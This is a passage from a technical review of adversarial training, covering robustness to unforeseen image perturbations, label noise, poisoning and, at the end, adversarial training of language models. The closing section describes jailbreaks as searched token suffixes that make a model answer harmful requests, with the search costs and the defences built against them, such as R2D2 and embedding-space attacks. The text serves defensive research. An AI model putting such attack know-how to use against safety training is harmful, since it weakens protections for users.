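Researchers still rely on the two extreme norms. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), for example, trains its ImageNet networks on ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks together. But the convex-hull argument covers only norms and has no counterpart for rotation, fog or warping. A defender who adds those families has to run their attacks too, either all on each batch or in alternation, which leaves fewer batches for each attack. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) consider retraining on all known attacks too computationally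 intensive to repeat whenever a new one is discovered, so they fine-tune the existing model instead.

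## Can training protect against perturbations nobody specified?

Some training methods give partial protection against perturbations the defender never listed, but each replaces the list with another assumption. Some assumption is unavoidable, because an attacker who could make any change could swap a photograph of a cat for one of a dog. The main proposals rely on access to an attacker, a measure of visual similarity, features that are stable under attack, or quick updates when a new attack appears.

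### Learning from an attacker instead of a definition

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, worked out what a learner can guarantee without a description of the perturbation set. They studied three kinds of access to an attacker:

- **A perfect attack oracle** takes a classifier and a labelled input. It either returns an allowed change that fools the classifier or confirms that no such change exists.
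- **An imperfect attack oracle** is an ordinary attack program such as PGD, which may miss a damaging change.
- **A live attacker** targets the classifier while it is in use. After each successful attack, the defender sees the altered input, learns the right answer and updates the classifier.

Their guarantees depend on the Littlestone dimension of the set of rules the learner chooses from. This is the number of mistakes an opponent can force even the best learner to make. The opponent picks the inputs one at a time and announces the right answer after each guess, but at least one rule in the set must fit all the announced answers.

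Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 8, and each rule answers "yes" up to some cut-off and "no" above it. The cut-off can be any of the eight numbers. The opponent starts with 5 and declares the learner's answer wrong, whatever it is, which leaves four possible cut-offs. Repeating this with a well-chosen number leaves two, then one, so the opponent can force three mistakes. A learner that always follows the majority of the remaining rules makes at most three. The Littlestone dimension is therefore 3, and for n cut-offs it is log₂ n, rounded down.

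The simplest algorithm of Montasser and colleagues has the perfect oracle attack each training example in turn. It updates the classifier after every successful attack and stops when a full pass finds none. If some rule in the set withstands every allowed change, each successful attack counts as one mistake in the game above. The number of updates therefore can't exceed the Littlestone dimension, L. To keep the robust error below a target τ, except with a small probability p, the algorithm needs on the order of

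m = (L + log(1/p)) / τ

training examples and m × L calls to the oracle.

A more elaborate algorithm needs a number of examples that depends on two measures of the rules instead of on L. The first is the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination. It is 1 for the cut-off rules, however many cut-offs there are. The second is a related measure that swaps the roles of inputs and rules. However, the number of oracle calls grows exponentially with these two measures and is still proportional to L.

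For the cut-off rules, every learner needs at least on the order of L calls in the worst case, even if it knows the exact distribution of clean inputs. If the cut-off can lie anywhere on a continuous line, the opponent can halve the interval forever, so L is infinite and no number of calls is enough. The VC dimension is still 1, and Montasser and colleagues showed in 2019 that a finite VC dimension is enough when the learner knows the perturbation set. Not knowing the set can therefore make a learnable problem unlearnable.

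The perfect oracle doesn't remove the need to define the set either. To confirm that no allowed change fools the classifier, the oracle needs a definition of the allowed changes, which someone must program into it. Montasser and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a perfect oracle is generally infeasible to compute even for simple sets. For "all images that look the same to a person", defenders have only approximations. In principle, a defender can add a perturbation family by building another oracle and calling each one in turn.

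An imperfect oracle is easier to build but gives a weaker guarantee. The learner keeps each classifier until an attack succeeds, then updates it, and stops when enough attacks in a row have failed against the same classifier. For the eight cut-offs, about 440 consecutive failures give 95% confidence that the attack succeeds less than 1% of the time, and the learner needs at most about 1,750 attacks in total. The guarantee covers only the attack program used in training, and a stronger search through the same perturbation set could succeed far more often.

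The result for a live attacker comes closest to a guarantee against unspecified perturbations. The best learner suffers at most L successful attacks, no matter what changes the attacker makes or how its strategy develops. This holds only if some rule in the set resists all of those changes, and if the defender notices each successful attack and finds out the right answer.

For a realistic network, the limit is also too high to be useful. An 18-layer network with 11.17 million 32-bit weights can represent at most 2 to the power of 357 million different rules, so counting rules gives a limit of 357 million successful attacks.

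### A broader set based on visual similarity

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, took a more practical approach and trained on one set broad enough to include many perturbation families. Ideally, the set would contain every change that a person can't notice. They approximated it with LPIPS, the network-based measure that MultiRobustBench also uses:

d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

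Here φ(x) lists a network's internal activations for picture x, rescaled so that large layers don't dominate. The perturbation set contains every picture within a chosen LPIPS distance of the original. The activations can come from the network being trained or from a separate one. Laidlaw and colleagues used AlexNet, an older image classifier, as the separate network.

To check the measure against human judgement, they showed online workers an original picture and an attacked one for a second each and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on seven kinds of attack at three sizes. The share of "different" answers correlated at 0.94 with the LPIPS distance computed with AlexNet.

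An LPIPS limit makes the attack harder to run, because clipping pixel values doesn't bring a picture back within the limit. The training attack instead maximises

L(x̃) − λ × max(0, d(x, x̃) − ε)

where L(x̃) is the attack's loss on the altered picture x̃. The penalty is zero within the limit ε and grows beyond it. Over the course of the attack, λ rises from 1 to 10, so the search becomes stricter as it goes on. To save time, the attack skips a final projection, and some training pictures end up slightly outside the set.

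With ten steps and the network's own features, this attack takes 21 forward and 11 backward passes, while PGD takes ten of each. By the count used earlier, a full update takes about 1.5 times as much computation as in PGD training.

The table shows the accuracy of 50-layer networks on 100 ImageNet classes. The perceptual networks did not train on any of the five attacks.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | JPEG | Warping | Recolouring | Union of the five |
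|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| ℓ2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| One of the five at random | 78.6% | 38.3% | 26.4% | 61.3% | 1.4% | 32.5% | 0.9% |
| Perceptual, own features | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet features | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% |

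Perceptual training achieved more than twice the union accuracy of the next best method. Models trained against a single attack still did much better on that attack, with 65.3% accuracy against warping and 69.3% against recolouring.

On CIFAR-10, the AlexNet version reached 27.8% union accuracy over four attacks. The max strategy, which trained on all four, reached 21.4% and took four times as long. But the AlexNet version had only 71.6% clean accuracy, compared with 84.0% for max. The version with its own features kept 82.4% clean accuracy, with union accuracy about the same as max's, at 21.9%.

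These attacks were new to the networks, but most of them probably fell within the set of changes used in training. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the five attacks produce very different pixel distances but similar LPIPS distances, so a single LPIPS limit can cover them all. Nearly every picture that was vulnerable to ℓ2 noise or warping was also vulnerable to an LPIPS attack. The results are therefore good evidence that training on one well-chosen set can cover many families, but they do little to show robustness to changes outside that set. A visible sticker, for example, can be far outside the limit without changing the right answer.

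The networks are also weak against some attacks within the limit. A slower and more thorough LPIPS attack cut the best ImageNet network's accuracy to 2.4% and the best CIFAR-10 network's to 9.8%. The CIFAR-10 attack had an LPIPS radius of 0.5, half the radius used in training. The faster attack used in training probably misses many of the worst changes.

The defender still has to choose the radius, and the choice greatly affects accuracy. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022), the AlexNet version trained at a radius of 0.5 had 2.1% union accuracy, compared with 27.8% at a radius of 1, but its clean accuracy was 15 points higher, at 86.6%.

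LPIPS is based on a neural network, so an attacker may be able to fool the measure as well as the classifier. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) raised this concern about perceptual training, and *R-LPIPS* (2023) showed that LPIPS is vulnerable to adversarial examples. A barely visible change could have a large LPIPS distance and so fall outside the set of perturbations covered by training.

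*R-LPIPS* makes the perceptual measure more robust by training it on ℓ∞ attacks, but this relies on a norm ball again, now in training the measure itself. The paper leaves perceptual training with the improved measure to future work.

### Training over a range of radii

A defender who knows the perturbation family may still not know the radius. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* trains one network on ℓ∞ attacks whose radius varies at random between 0 and 8/255. The network takes the radius as an extra input and uses it to rescale and shift its internal features. This increases the number of weights by 4.6% and adds almost no computation to a forward pass.

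The table compares this network with two 18-layer fixed-radius networks on CIFAR-10. The variable-radius network receives the attack's true radius as its extra input.

| Training radius | Clean | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 65.51% | 36.57% | 56.07% | 26.78% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 65.71% | 43.10% | 56.97% | 31.29% |
| Variable | 93.85% | 66.36% | 45.16% | 54.66% | 25.28% |

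Under PGD, the variable-radius network beats the other two. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, it is 6 points worse than the network trained at that radius, and 13 points worse with a wide 28-layer design. These results contradict the paper's statement that its method matches or beats the best fixed-radius network at every radius and under every attack tested.

In practice, an attacker won't reveal the radius. If the defender sets the extra input to zero and the attacker uses 8/255, accuracy under PGD falls to 11.7%. Always setting it to 8/255 avoids this but lowers clean accuracy from 93.9% to 87.4%. The paper leaves estimating the radius from the input to future work.

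### Keeping the network's features stable

Any attack must change a network's internal features to change its answer. If the features barely change under known attacks, they may also change less under unknown ones. Dai and colleagues based a bound and a training method on this idea.

They define the variation of a feature extractor h over a perturbation set T as

V(h, T) = E [ max over x₁, x₂ in T(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

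This is the largest distance between the features of any two allowed versions of an input, averaged over inputs. Let S be the perturbation set used in training, and let T be a larger set that contains S. Let L_S and L_T be the average worst-case losses over the two sets. Then

L_T − L_S ≤ ρ × σ × V(h, T)

where σ limits how fast the final classifier's output can change with the features, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with that output. In the main experiments, h is the whole network up to its output scores, so σ is 1. For the usual classification loss, ρ is at most √2. If the variation over T is 0.1, the unknown attack can therefore raise the average loss by at most 0.14 above its level under the known attack.

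The defender can't measure V(h, T) without knowing T, so the method needs another condition. There must be an increasing function s, which approaches zero as its input does, such that

V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S))

for every feature extractor that the network could learn. Reducing the variation over the known set then also lowers the limit on the variation over the unknown one. For a linear feature extractor, doubling the radius of an ℓ∞ attack exactly doubles the variation, so s(v) = 2v. Dai and colleagues proved that a suitable function exists for linear extractors and norm-limited noise, provided that no input direction affects the features vastly more than another.

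The condition can fail when the unknown attack works differently from the known ones. Suppose S contains only brightness changes and T also includes rotations. A network could learn features that ignore brightness but respond strongly to rotation. Variation would then be zero over S and large over T, so no suitable function would exist.

To test whether real networks satisfy the condition, Dai and colleagues measured variation in 315 saved versions of 18-layer networks for each training attack. For ℓ∞ and ℓ2 noise, variation over the larger set always stayed below a straight line with a fairly small slope. This supports the method for those kinds of noise, but the researchers did not run the same test for warping or recolouring.

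The training method adds λ × V(h, S) to the adversarial loss, where V(h, S) is the variation. A PGD search estimates it by adjusting two altered versions of the same picture to make their features as different as possible. The table gives results for 18-layer networks. In the warping column, a picture counts as correct only if the network also resists the training attack. The last column adds recolouring and larger ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks.

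| Dataset and training attack | Penalty | Clean | Training attack | Warping | Union of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | No | 88.49% | 66.65% | 0.76% | 0.33% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | Yes | 85.21% | 67.38% | 34.40% | 11.77% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | No | 82.83% | 47.47% | 4.38% | 2.48% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | Yes | 72.91% | 48.84% | 18.62% | 12.59% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | No | 60.92% | 36.01% | 1.80% | 0.40% |
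| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | Yes | 51.53% | 38.26% | 5.12% | 3.11% |
| ImageNette, ℓ∞ | No | 80.56% | 49.63% | 34.27% | 25.68% |
| ImageNette, ℓ∞ | Yes | 78.01% | 50.80% | 42.37% | 31.82% |

ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The penalty helped against warping in every case and slightly improved robustness to the training attack. But on CIFAR-10, union accuracy was about 12%, barely above the 10% a network gets by giving every image the same label. Clean accuracy also fell by up to ten points in these tests, and by 13 on a wide network.

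The penalty worked better with perceptual training. At an LPIPS radius of 0.5, it raised union accuracy from 2.1% to 24.9% and accuracy under the thorough LPIPS attack from 2.2% to 29.7%, while clean accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. At a radius of 1, union accuracy rose by one point, to 28.8%, but accuracy under the LPIPS attack tripled to 30.8%. Dai and colleagues caution that their bound can be loose and may poorly predict the loss under an unforeseen attack.

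### Updating the model after each new attack

Three years later, in work on continual training, Dai and colleagues tested several such penalties on CIFAR-10. They trained each network on only one of 12 attacks and tested it against all 12. The penalties raised average accuracy by a few points, but the best union accuracy was 8.4%, below the 10% a model would get by always giving the same answer. They therefore mainly propose updating the model whenever a new attack appears.

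One formulation sets two limits on the loss. A strict limit applies to attacks the defender has known about for some time, and a looser one applies during a grace period after the defender discovers a new attack. Shortening the grace period requires fast updates, and meeting the looser limit requires the model to have some robustness to the new attack before the update.

Regularised continual robust training adds a penalty on the largest distance between the output scores for a clean picture and for its attacked versions. For any two attacks, the difference in average loss is at most a constant times the sum of these distances, plus a sampling error. Unlike the 2022 bound, this bound does not require one perturbation set to contain the other. But the sum includes the distance under the unknown attack, which the defender can't reduce directly.

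In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, a wide 28-layer network first trained for 100 epochs (17.17 hours) on ℓ2 attacks with the penalty. The experiment then introduced warping, ℓ∞ noise and recolouring one at a time. After each addition, the network was fine-tuned for ten epochs on all the attacks introduced so far, with more batches for the attacks that caused more errors, as in E-AT.

| New attack | Accuracy against it before the update | Accuracy after | Union accuracy on known attacks after | Fine-tuning time |
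|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warping | 48.23% | 65.14% | 55.83% | 3.47 hours |
| ℓ∞ | 15.36% | 36.59% | 35.68% | 2.87 hours |
| Recolouring | 72.16% | 72.35% | 34.92% | 3.35 hours |

The accuracy before each update measures how exposed the model is during the grace period. The penalty greatly improved accuracy against warping, which was only 2.08% for an ℓ2-trained network without it. It gave little protection against ℓ∞ noise. Fine-tuning on warping cut accuracy against that attack from 34.00% after the initial training to 15.36%, so an update for one attack can leave the model more exposed to the next.

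Fine-tuning on the new attack alone also reduces robustness to earlier ones. When Dai and colleagues fine-tuned on ℓ∞ noise without the penalty, accuracy against warping fell from 54.50% to 11.17%. With the penalty, it fell from 61.50% to 47.33%.

The table compares the full sequence of updates with a single training run from scratch on all four attacks. For the runs from scratch, the hours cover only training up to the best epoch.

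| Method | Clean | Average over attacks | Union | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, max | 84.30% | 54.18% | 37.44% | 61.09 hours |
| From scratch, average | 87.77% | 54.50% | 30.39% | 51.55 hours |
| From scratch, random attack per batch | 86.32% | 54.27% | 30.76% | 13.15 hours |
| Updates without the penalty | 86.64% | 54.41% | 29.44% | 15.69 hours |
| Updates with the penalty | 87.62% | 58.85% | 34.92% | 26.86 hours |

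The penalised updates took less than half as long as the max strategy and scored 2.5 points lower on the union. Training from scratch on a random attack per batch took about half as long as the penalised updates and scored another four points lower. For a model already in use, the time needed to respond to the latest attack matters more than the total training time. When the recolouring attack appeared, the update took 3.35 hours, while retraining with max would have taken 61 hours. But updates can leave a model less robust than training from scratch, as they did on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette.

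The grace period begins only when the defender discovers the attack. In Dai and colleagues' motivating example, a research group publishes the attack, so the defender can start fine-tuning at once. An attacker who keeps a method secret can use it until someone notices, and then for the few hours the update takes.

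## What does adversarial training assume about labels?

Each method discussed so far needs a correct label for every attacked input, and nearly all of them reuse the original input's label. This works only if that label is correct for the original and stays correct under every allowed change. Adversarial training often tolerates a few wrong labels, but it cannot detect when an attack has changed the correct label. In one small study, attacks on the most robust CIFAR-10 model altered some images so much that people misclassified roughly 10% of the test set.

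### One wrong label on a line

Suppose eleven inputs lie on a line at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The correct label is "yes" for all of them, but the one at 0.5 is labeled "no". An attacker may move an input by up to 0.2.

Ordinary training can fit all eleven labels with a classifier that answers "no" at 0.5 and "yes" everywhere else. Adversarial training can't, because the "no" label now applies to everything from 0.3 to 0.7, which includes four inputs with the label "yes". The labels of those four inputs also apply at 0.5. Some of the labels must therefore fail under attack, and the number depends on the classifier:

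| Where the classifier answers "no" | Labels that fail under attack |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1 |
| Only at 0.5 | 5 |
| From 0.3 to 0.7 | 9 − 1 = 8 |

The classifier with the fewest failures ignores the wrong label only because the neighbours are close. If the inputs were 0.5 apart, no two labels would conflict, and a classifier could learn the wrong label across the whole range around its input. CIFAR-10 is more like this second case. At a radius of 8/255, two labels conflict only if their pictures differ by at most 16/255 in every colour value, which hardly ever happens. Whether a network learns a wrong label therefore depends largely on how it classifies the inputs between training pictures.

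### How much harm wrong labels do

Fitting a wrong label makes the inputs around it vulnerable. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved this for data that fall into K small clusters of radius ρ, each containing only one class. Let the clusters together hold at least a share c₁ of the data, and let each hold at least c₂/K. If a share η of the labels is flipped at random, then with

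m ≥ K/(η × c₂) × ln(K/δ)

training examples, every cluster contains a wrong label with probability at least 1 − δ. An attacker who can move inputs by 2ρ then fools any classifier that fits all the labels on at least a share c₁ of inputs. With 100 clusters, c₁ and c₂ both at 0.9, 1% wrong labels and δ = 5%, about 84,500 examples are enough for 90% of inputs to be vulnerable.

In *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, Paleka and Sanyal (2022) proved a similar result without assuming clusters, but their result requires far more data. They roughly estimate that it would need over 10^784 examples to explain the vulnerability that networks already show after training on 50,000 MNIST digits with wrong labels. They conclude that the way networks fit data makes the harm from wrong labels much worse than it has to be.

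Adversarial training reduces this harm by leaving some wrong labels unlearned. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training pictures. An ordinary network fitted the entire training set, while a network adversarially trained at a radius of 0.3 got 997 training pictures wrong, all but three of which had random labels. Allowing for random labels that happened to be right, about 8,100 pictures must have had wrong labels. The adversarially trained network therefore still learned about seven out of eight of the wrong labels.

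In *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with 10% to 40% wrong labels. By epoch 100, the ordinary networks fitted wrong labels as well as right ones, and their test accuracy had fallen from an earlier peak. The adversarially trained networks fitted wrong labels much less well, and their clean test accuracy did not clearly decline late in training. More wrong labels still lowered their accuracy on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST, adversarially trained networks did about as well with wrong labels as with correct ones.

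The protection also depends on the training method. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, gave every CIFAR-10 training picture a random label. PGD training failed to converge, but TRADES reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training set, even under attack, so networks can learn wrong labels robustly. TRADES fits the unperturbed pictures first, and PGD training also succeeded when the researchers started with unperturbed pictures and phased in the attacks.

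Leaving labels unlearned hurts accuracy, because some of those labels are correct. Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks also fail to learn unusual training pictures, such as a rare kind of cat, and then misclassify similar test pictures. As the ℓ2 training radius rose from 0 to 1, a 50-layer network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.98% to 86.03% on training pictures and from 95.25% to 81.62% on test pictures. Failing to learn rare examples probably explains part of the drop.

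Experiments with random label errors may exaggerate the harm from human mistakes. Paleka and Sanyal trained 34-layer networks on CIFAR-10 labels from human annotators, about 9% of which were wrong. These networks were almost as robust as those trained on the original labels, while random errors at the same rate clearly reduced robustness. People tend to mislabel unusual pictures, which have few similar pictures for a wrong label to affect. None of the networks were adversarially trained, so the comparison doesn't show how the two kinds of error would affect adversarial training.

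### Using attacks to find wrong labels

If a network doesn't learn a wrong label during adversarial training, an attack on that picture should succeed almost at once. Zhu and colleagues use this as a test, counting the PGD steps needed to make the network disagree with the recorded label, up to ten on CIFAR-10. A count of zero means the network disagrees before any attack, as the best classifier on the line does at 0.5.

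The step count separated right from wrong labels better than the loss did, especially when 40% of labels had been swapped between similar classes. If a picture has a low step count and a high loss, the paper's training method replaces its label with the network's own prediction and continues adversarial training. But correctly labelled pictures with odd shapes or confusing backgrounds also have low counts, so the method may relabel some of the rare examples that the network most needs to learn.

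Later work has found a setting where adversarial training makes label errors worse. *FrameShield* (2025) trains detectors for unusual events in video, using guessed labels for parts of the training data. If a frame shows an unusual event but is labelled "normal", the attack raises the loss for "normal" by making the frame look even more unusual. The training procedure summarises each video by selecting some of its frames. It then keeps selecting the mislabelled one, so correctly labelled neighbours can't outweigh the error. *FrameShield* argues that this can stop training from converging, and adds artificial anomalies to the training data to reduce the reliance on guessed labels.

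*Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) also uses a form of adversarial training to identify wrong labels and reduce their influence. But its adversary changes each example's weight in the loss, not the inputs, so the method is not evidence that training on adversarially perturbed images identifies wrong labels.

### When the attack changes the right answer

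Correct labels can also conflict. Suppose the line extends to 1.1, where the correct answer is "no". The label at 1.0 is "yes", and a radius of 0.2 applies it up to 1.2, so adversarial training penalises the correct answer at 1.1. A classifier that answers "yes" throughout this range is wrong at 1.1, but an attack starting from 1.0 doesn't reveal the mistake because it searches only for changes in the classifier's answer.

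Sanyal and colleagues credit Jacobsen and colleagues with describing this problem in neural networks. A network can be so insensitive to some features that an attacker can change what a picture shows without changing the network's prediction. Robust accuracy doesn't measure these failures, and a larger training radius could make them more likely.

Bartoldson and colleagues checked how often attacks make the original label wrong. Three members of their research group labelled the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test pictures on which AutoAttack fooled their record-setting model, first in the attacked versions and then in the clean ones. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions. The people labelled about 64% of the attacked pictures correctly on average. If they would also have labelled the other 7,371 test pictures correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

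The figure of roughly 10% is therefore an estimate of human error. Not all of that error comes from the attack, since the same people misread more than a tenth of the clean versions. Bartoldson and colleagues used a stricter rule to decide which labels no longer fitted. They kept a label if at least two of the four judges chose it, or if one chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 labels, or 7.3% of the test set, no longer fitted. In 39% of those cases, most of the judges made the same mistake as the network, such as seeing a dog in a picture that had clearly shown a horse before the attack.

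This limits useful progress, because a classifier that labeled attacked pictures as these people did would score about 90%, close to the plateau that the scaling formula predicts. To score much higher, it would have to give labels that people no longer consider right. Removing the 727 pictures raises the record model's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. On that basis, 727 of the model's 2,629 apparent errors (28%) would be errors in the test.

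The exact limit is uncertain because the study had only three human participants, all from the team that built the model. The limit also depends on the model under attack. Earlier research cited by Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones, so the test labels may become less reliable as models improve. The weaker attacks used in training can also make labels unreliable. One training-style example labeled "horse" could pass for either a horse or a dog after a ten-step attack.

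### Labels that are only partly right

An attack can make a picture more ambiguous without changing its most likely label. Suppose 90% of people would call an attacked picture a horse and 10% would call it a dog. Standard adversarial training still uses a one-hot label, which gives "horse" 100% and every other class zero. Across a large set of such pictures, this amounts to 10% wrong labels, according to *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021).

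They also derived a lower bound on the share of wrong labels. Its main term is

(ε/2) × (1 − q) × (σ/L)

where ε is the radius and q is the average probability that the recorded label is right for a clean picture. L limits how fast the true label probabilities change with the input, and σ is the smallest curvature of those probabilities. The term grows with the radius and vanishes if every clean picture is completely unambiguous.

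Both Dong papers use such labels to explain robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test pictures peaks and then falls as training continues. The fall disappears at small radii, as the explanation predicts. In another test, Chengyu Dong and colleagues attacked 5,000 training pictures once at a radius of 16/255, then trained a network on them in the ordinary way. It overfitted, but a network trained on pictures with much larger random noise did not.

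Their remedy mixes the original label with the prediction of a network that has already gone through adversarial training. If the original label is "horse", the network gives "horse" 60%, and the prediction has a weight of 0.8, then the new label gives "horse" 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 100% = 68%. The method uses held-out pictures to set this weight and a second number that softens or sharpens the predictions. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for 18-layer networks.

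| Dataset | One-hot labels, best | One-hot labels, end | Mixed labels, best | Mixed labels, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.35% | 41.42% | 49.05% | 48.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.79% | 19.75% | 26.36% | 26.24% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.20% | 15.40% | 18.29% | 18.39% |

Mixed labels nearly eliminate the fall, but training the first network roughly doubles the computation. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues do without that network by keeping a running average of the network's own predictions for each picture and penalising large departures from it. This raised the final CIFAR-10 accuracy from 41.84% to 49.62%. Training only on pictures whose labels seemed reliable gave 48.49%, which suggests that softening doubtful labels is better than discarding the pictures. *Soften to Defend* (2024) also links robust overfitting to inaccurate labels and refines them during training.

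These gains don't prove that bad labels cause robust overfitting, because several other methods reduce it without changing any labels, for instance by making the loss less sensitive to small changes in the weights. Chengyu Dong and colleagues suggest that these methods also suppress label noise, but the explanation becomes hard to test if every method that works is assumed to do so.

### How many labels do people have to supply?

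Robust accuracy takes more examples than clean accuracy, but people don't have to label all of them. A defender can train an ordinary classifier on a small labelled set, use it to predict labels for many unlabelled pictures, and use both sets for adversarial training. Zhu and colleagues trace this approach to two papers from 2019, *Unlabeled data improves adversarial robustness* by Carmon and colleagues and *Are labels required for improving adversarial robustness?* by Alayrac, Uesato and colleagues.

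The Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues shows why guessed labels can be enough. In that model, one labelled example is enough for high clean accuracy, and averaging many more makes the classifier robust. Let the first classifier guess the labels of those extra examples, and let p be the share it gets wrong. Each wrong guess cancels out a right one, so the average points in almost the same direction as before but is shorter by a factor of 1 − 2p. Making up for this takes about

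1/(1 − 2p)²

times as many examples. That is 4% more if 1% of the guesses are wrong and 56% more if 10% are wrong. The model needs only one true label, however many input values there are. Real guesses are less forgiving, because a classifier tends to make the same mistake on similar pictures, and such mistakes don't cancel out.

Bartoldson and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on 300 million synthetic pictures and no original photographs. It reached 71.7% robust accuracy, one percentage point above the previous record. Nobody labelled the synthetic pictures by hand, though the image generators had learned from CIFAR-10. Human labels for the 50,000 original training pictures therefore seem to be enough to support training on a much larger set, at least when a generator can produce good pictures of the same kind.

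Unlabelled pictures from an untrusted source are riskier. When Zhu and colleagues attacked more than about a fifth of the unlabelled pictures, an ordinary classifier's guesses became much less accurate. An adversarially trained classifier guessed more accurately than the ordinary one on heavily attacked sets, but less accurately on clean pictures.

### Poisoned training data

Adversarial training takes the training examples and their labels as given. The attacker in its objective acts after training and can change only the input. The objective has no term for poisoning attacks, in which someone tampers with the training data before or during collection, for example by adding pictures with false labels. Zhao therefore treats poisoning separately from robust optimisation.

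For classifiers that fit every training label, random label errors can be nearly as harmful as errors placed by an attacker. Paleka and Sanyal showed that random errors, with twice the attack radius and a training set larger by a logarithmic factor, cause at least half as much adversarial risk as the best poisoning attack.

Adversarial training can ignore isolated label errors but not concentrated ones. Suppose a poisoner adds eight more "no" examples at 0.5 to the original line, making nine there. Answering "yes" everywhere now fails on nine labels, while answering "no" from 0.3 to 0.7 fails on only eight. The best classifier under the adversarial objective is therefore wrong across that whole range, even with no attack at test time. Ordinary training could fit the same poisoned data by answering "no" at 0.5 alone.

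## Do the same limits hold for language models and game-playing systems?

Both limits hold for language models and Go programs, but in a different form. Training a language model against attacks on its internal representations takes far less compute than training it against attacks on its text. Adversarial training also protects well against known attacks and often against similar ones, but attackers who adapt to the trained system still succeed, even in Go, where they can only make legal moves.

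### What changes with text

A language model reads text as tokens (word fragments). In a jailbreak, an attacker rephrases a harmful request or adds tokens to it so that the model answers instead of refusing. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible suffixes of 20 tokens. That is far fewer than the allowed versions of one CIFAR-10 picture, but the suffixes are harder to search because PGD can change a pixel value gradually, while a token can only be swapped for another token. The attacker can use the gradient only to pick promising replacements, and then has to run the model on many of them to find one that helps.

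It is also hard to say which changes to allow. The number of changed tokens is a poor guide to whether the right answer has changed, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while a complete rewrite can preserve it.

The right answer for a language model is a kind of behaviour, such as refusing, and a model can refuse in countless ways. Researchers usually have another language model judge whether an attack succeeded. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, checked one such judge by hand and estimated that in some cases most of the successes it counted may have been false. Attack success rates for language models are therefore less exact than robust accuracies for image classifiers.

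### Three ways to pay for the search

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, trained directly on text attacks. Optimising a single suffix against a model with 7 billion weights took 20 minutes on an A100 GPU. Their method, R2D2, borrows an idea from fast training for image classifiers and keeps a pool of 180 attacked prompts. Before each update, it runs five search steps on each of eight prompts from the pool, picking up where the last search stopped. Every 50 updates, it resets 20% of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

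The 500 updates took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. Optimising eight prompts from scratch for every update would have taken over 1,300 GPU-hours for the attacks alone.

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, avoided the search through text by attacking embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model first converts tokens. An attack can change these numbers smoothly. Theirs takes ten gradient steps and moves each embedding by at most 5–10% of the average embedding's size. The changed embeddings need not correspond to any real text.

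One of these attacks takes 20 forward and backward passes, compared with 2,570 for R2D2's five search steps. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that R2D2 needs 299 times as many passes over a whole run, but they assume 2,000 updates for R2D2, four times as many as Mazeika and colleagues describe. The saving in time is also large. CAPO, one of their two methods, makes 360 updates, which would take about 19 minutes at the measured 3.2 seconds per update on one A100. CAPO also saves work by training only a small set of added weights.

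Their other method, CAT, uses this loss on harmful requests:

loss = −log p(safe answer) + log p(harmful answer)

Both probabilities are for the attacked prompt, and the attack is optimized to make one particular harmful answer as likely as possible. The second term falls without limit as the harmful answer becomes less likely, so Xhonneux and colleagues cap both terms. They also train on ordinary conversations, because a model could otherwise do well in training by refusing everything.

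CAPO does not require training on ordinary conversations. Its loss is lowest when the log-odds of the safe answer over the harmful one are 1/(2β) higher than in the original model, where β is a setting. With β = 0.25, the target increase is 2, which makes the odds about 7.4 times higher. Exceeding the target raises the loss, so training does not push the model further from the original.

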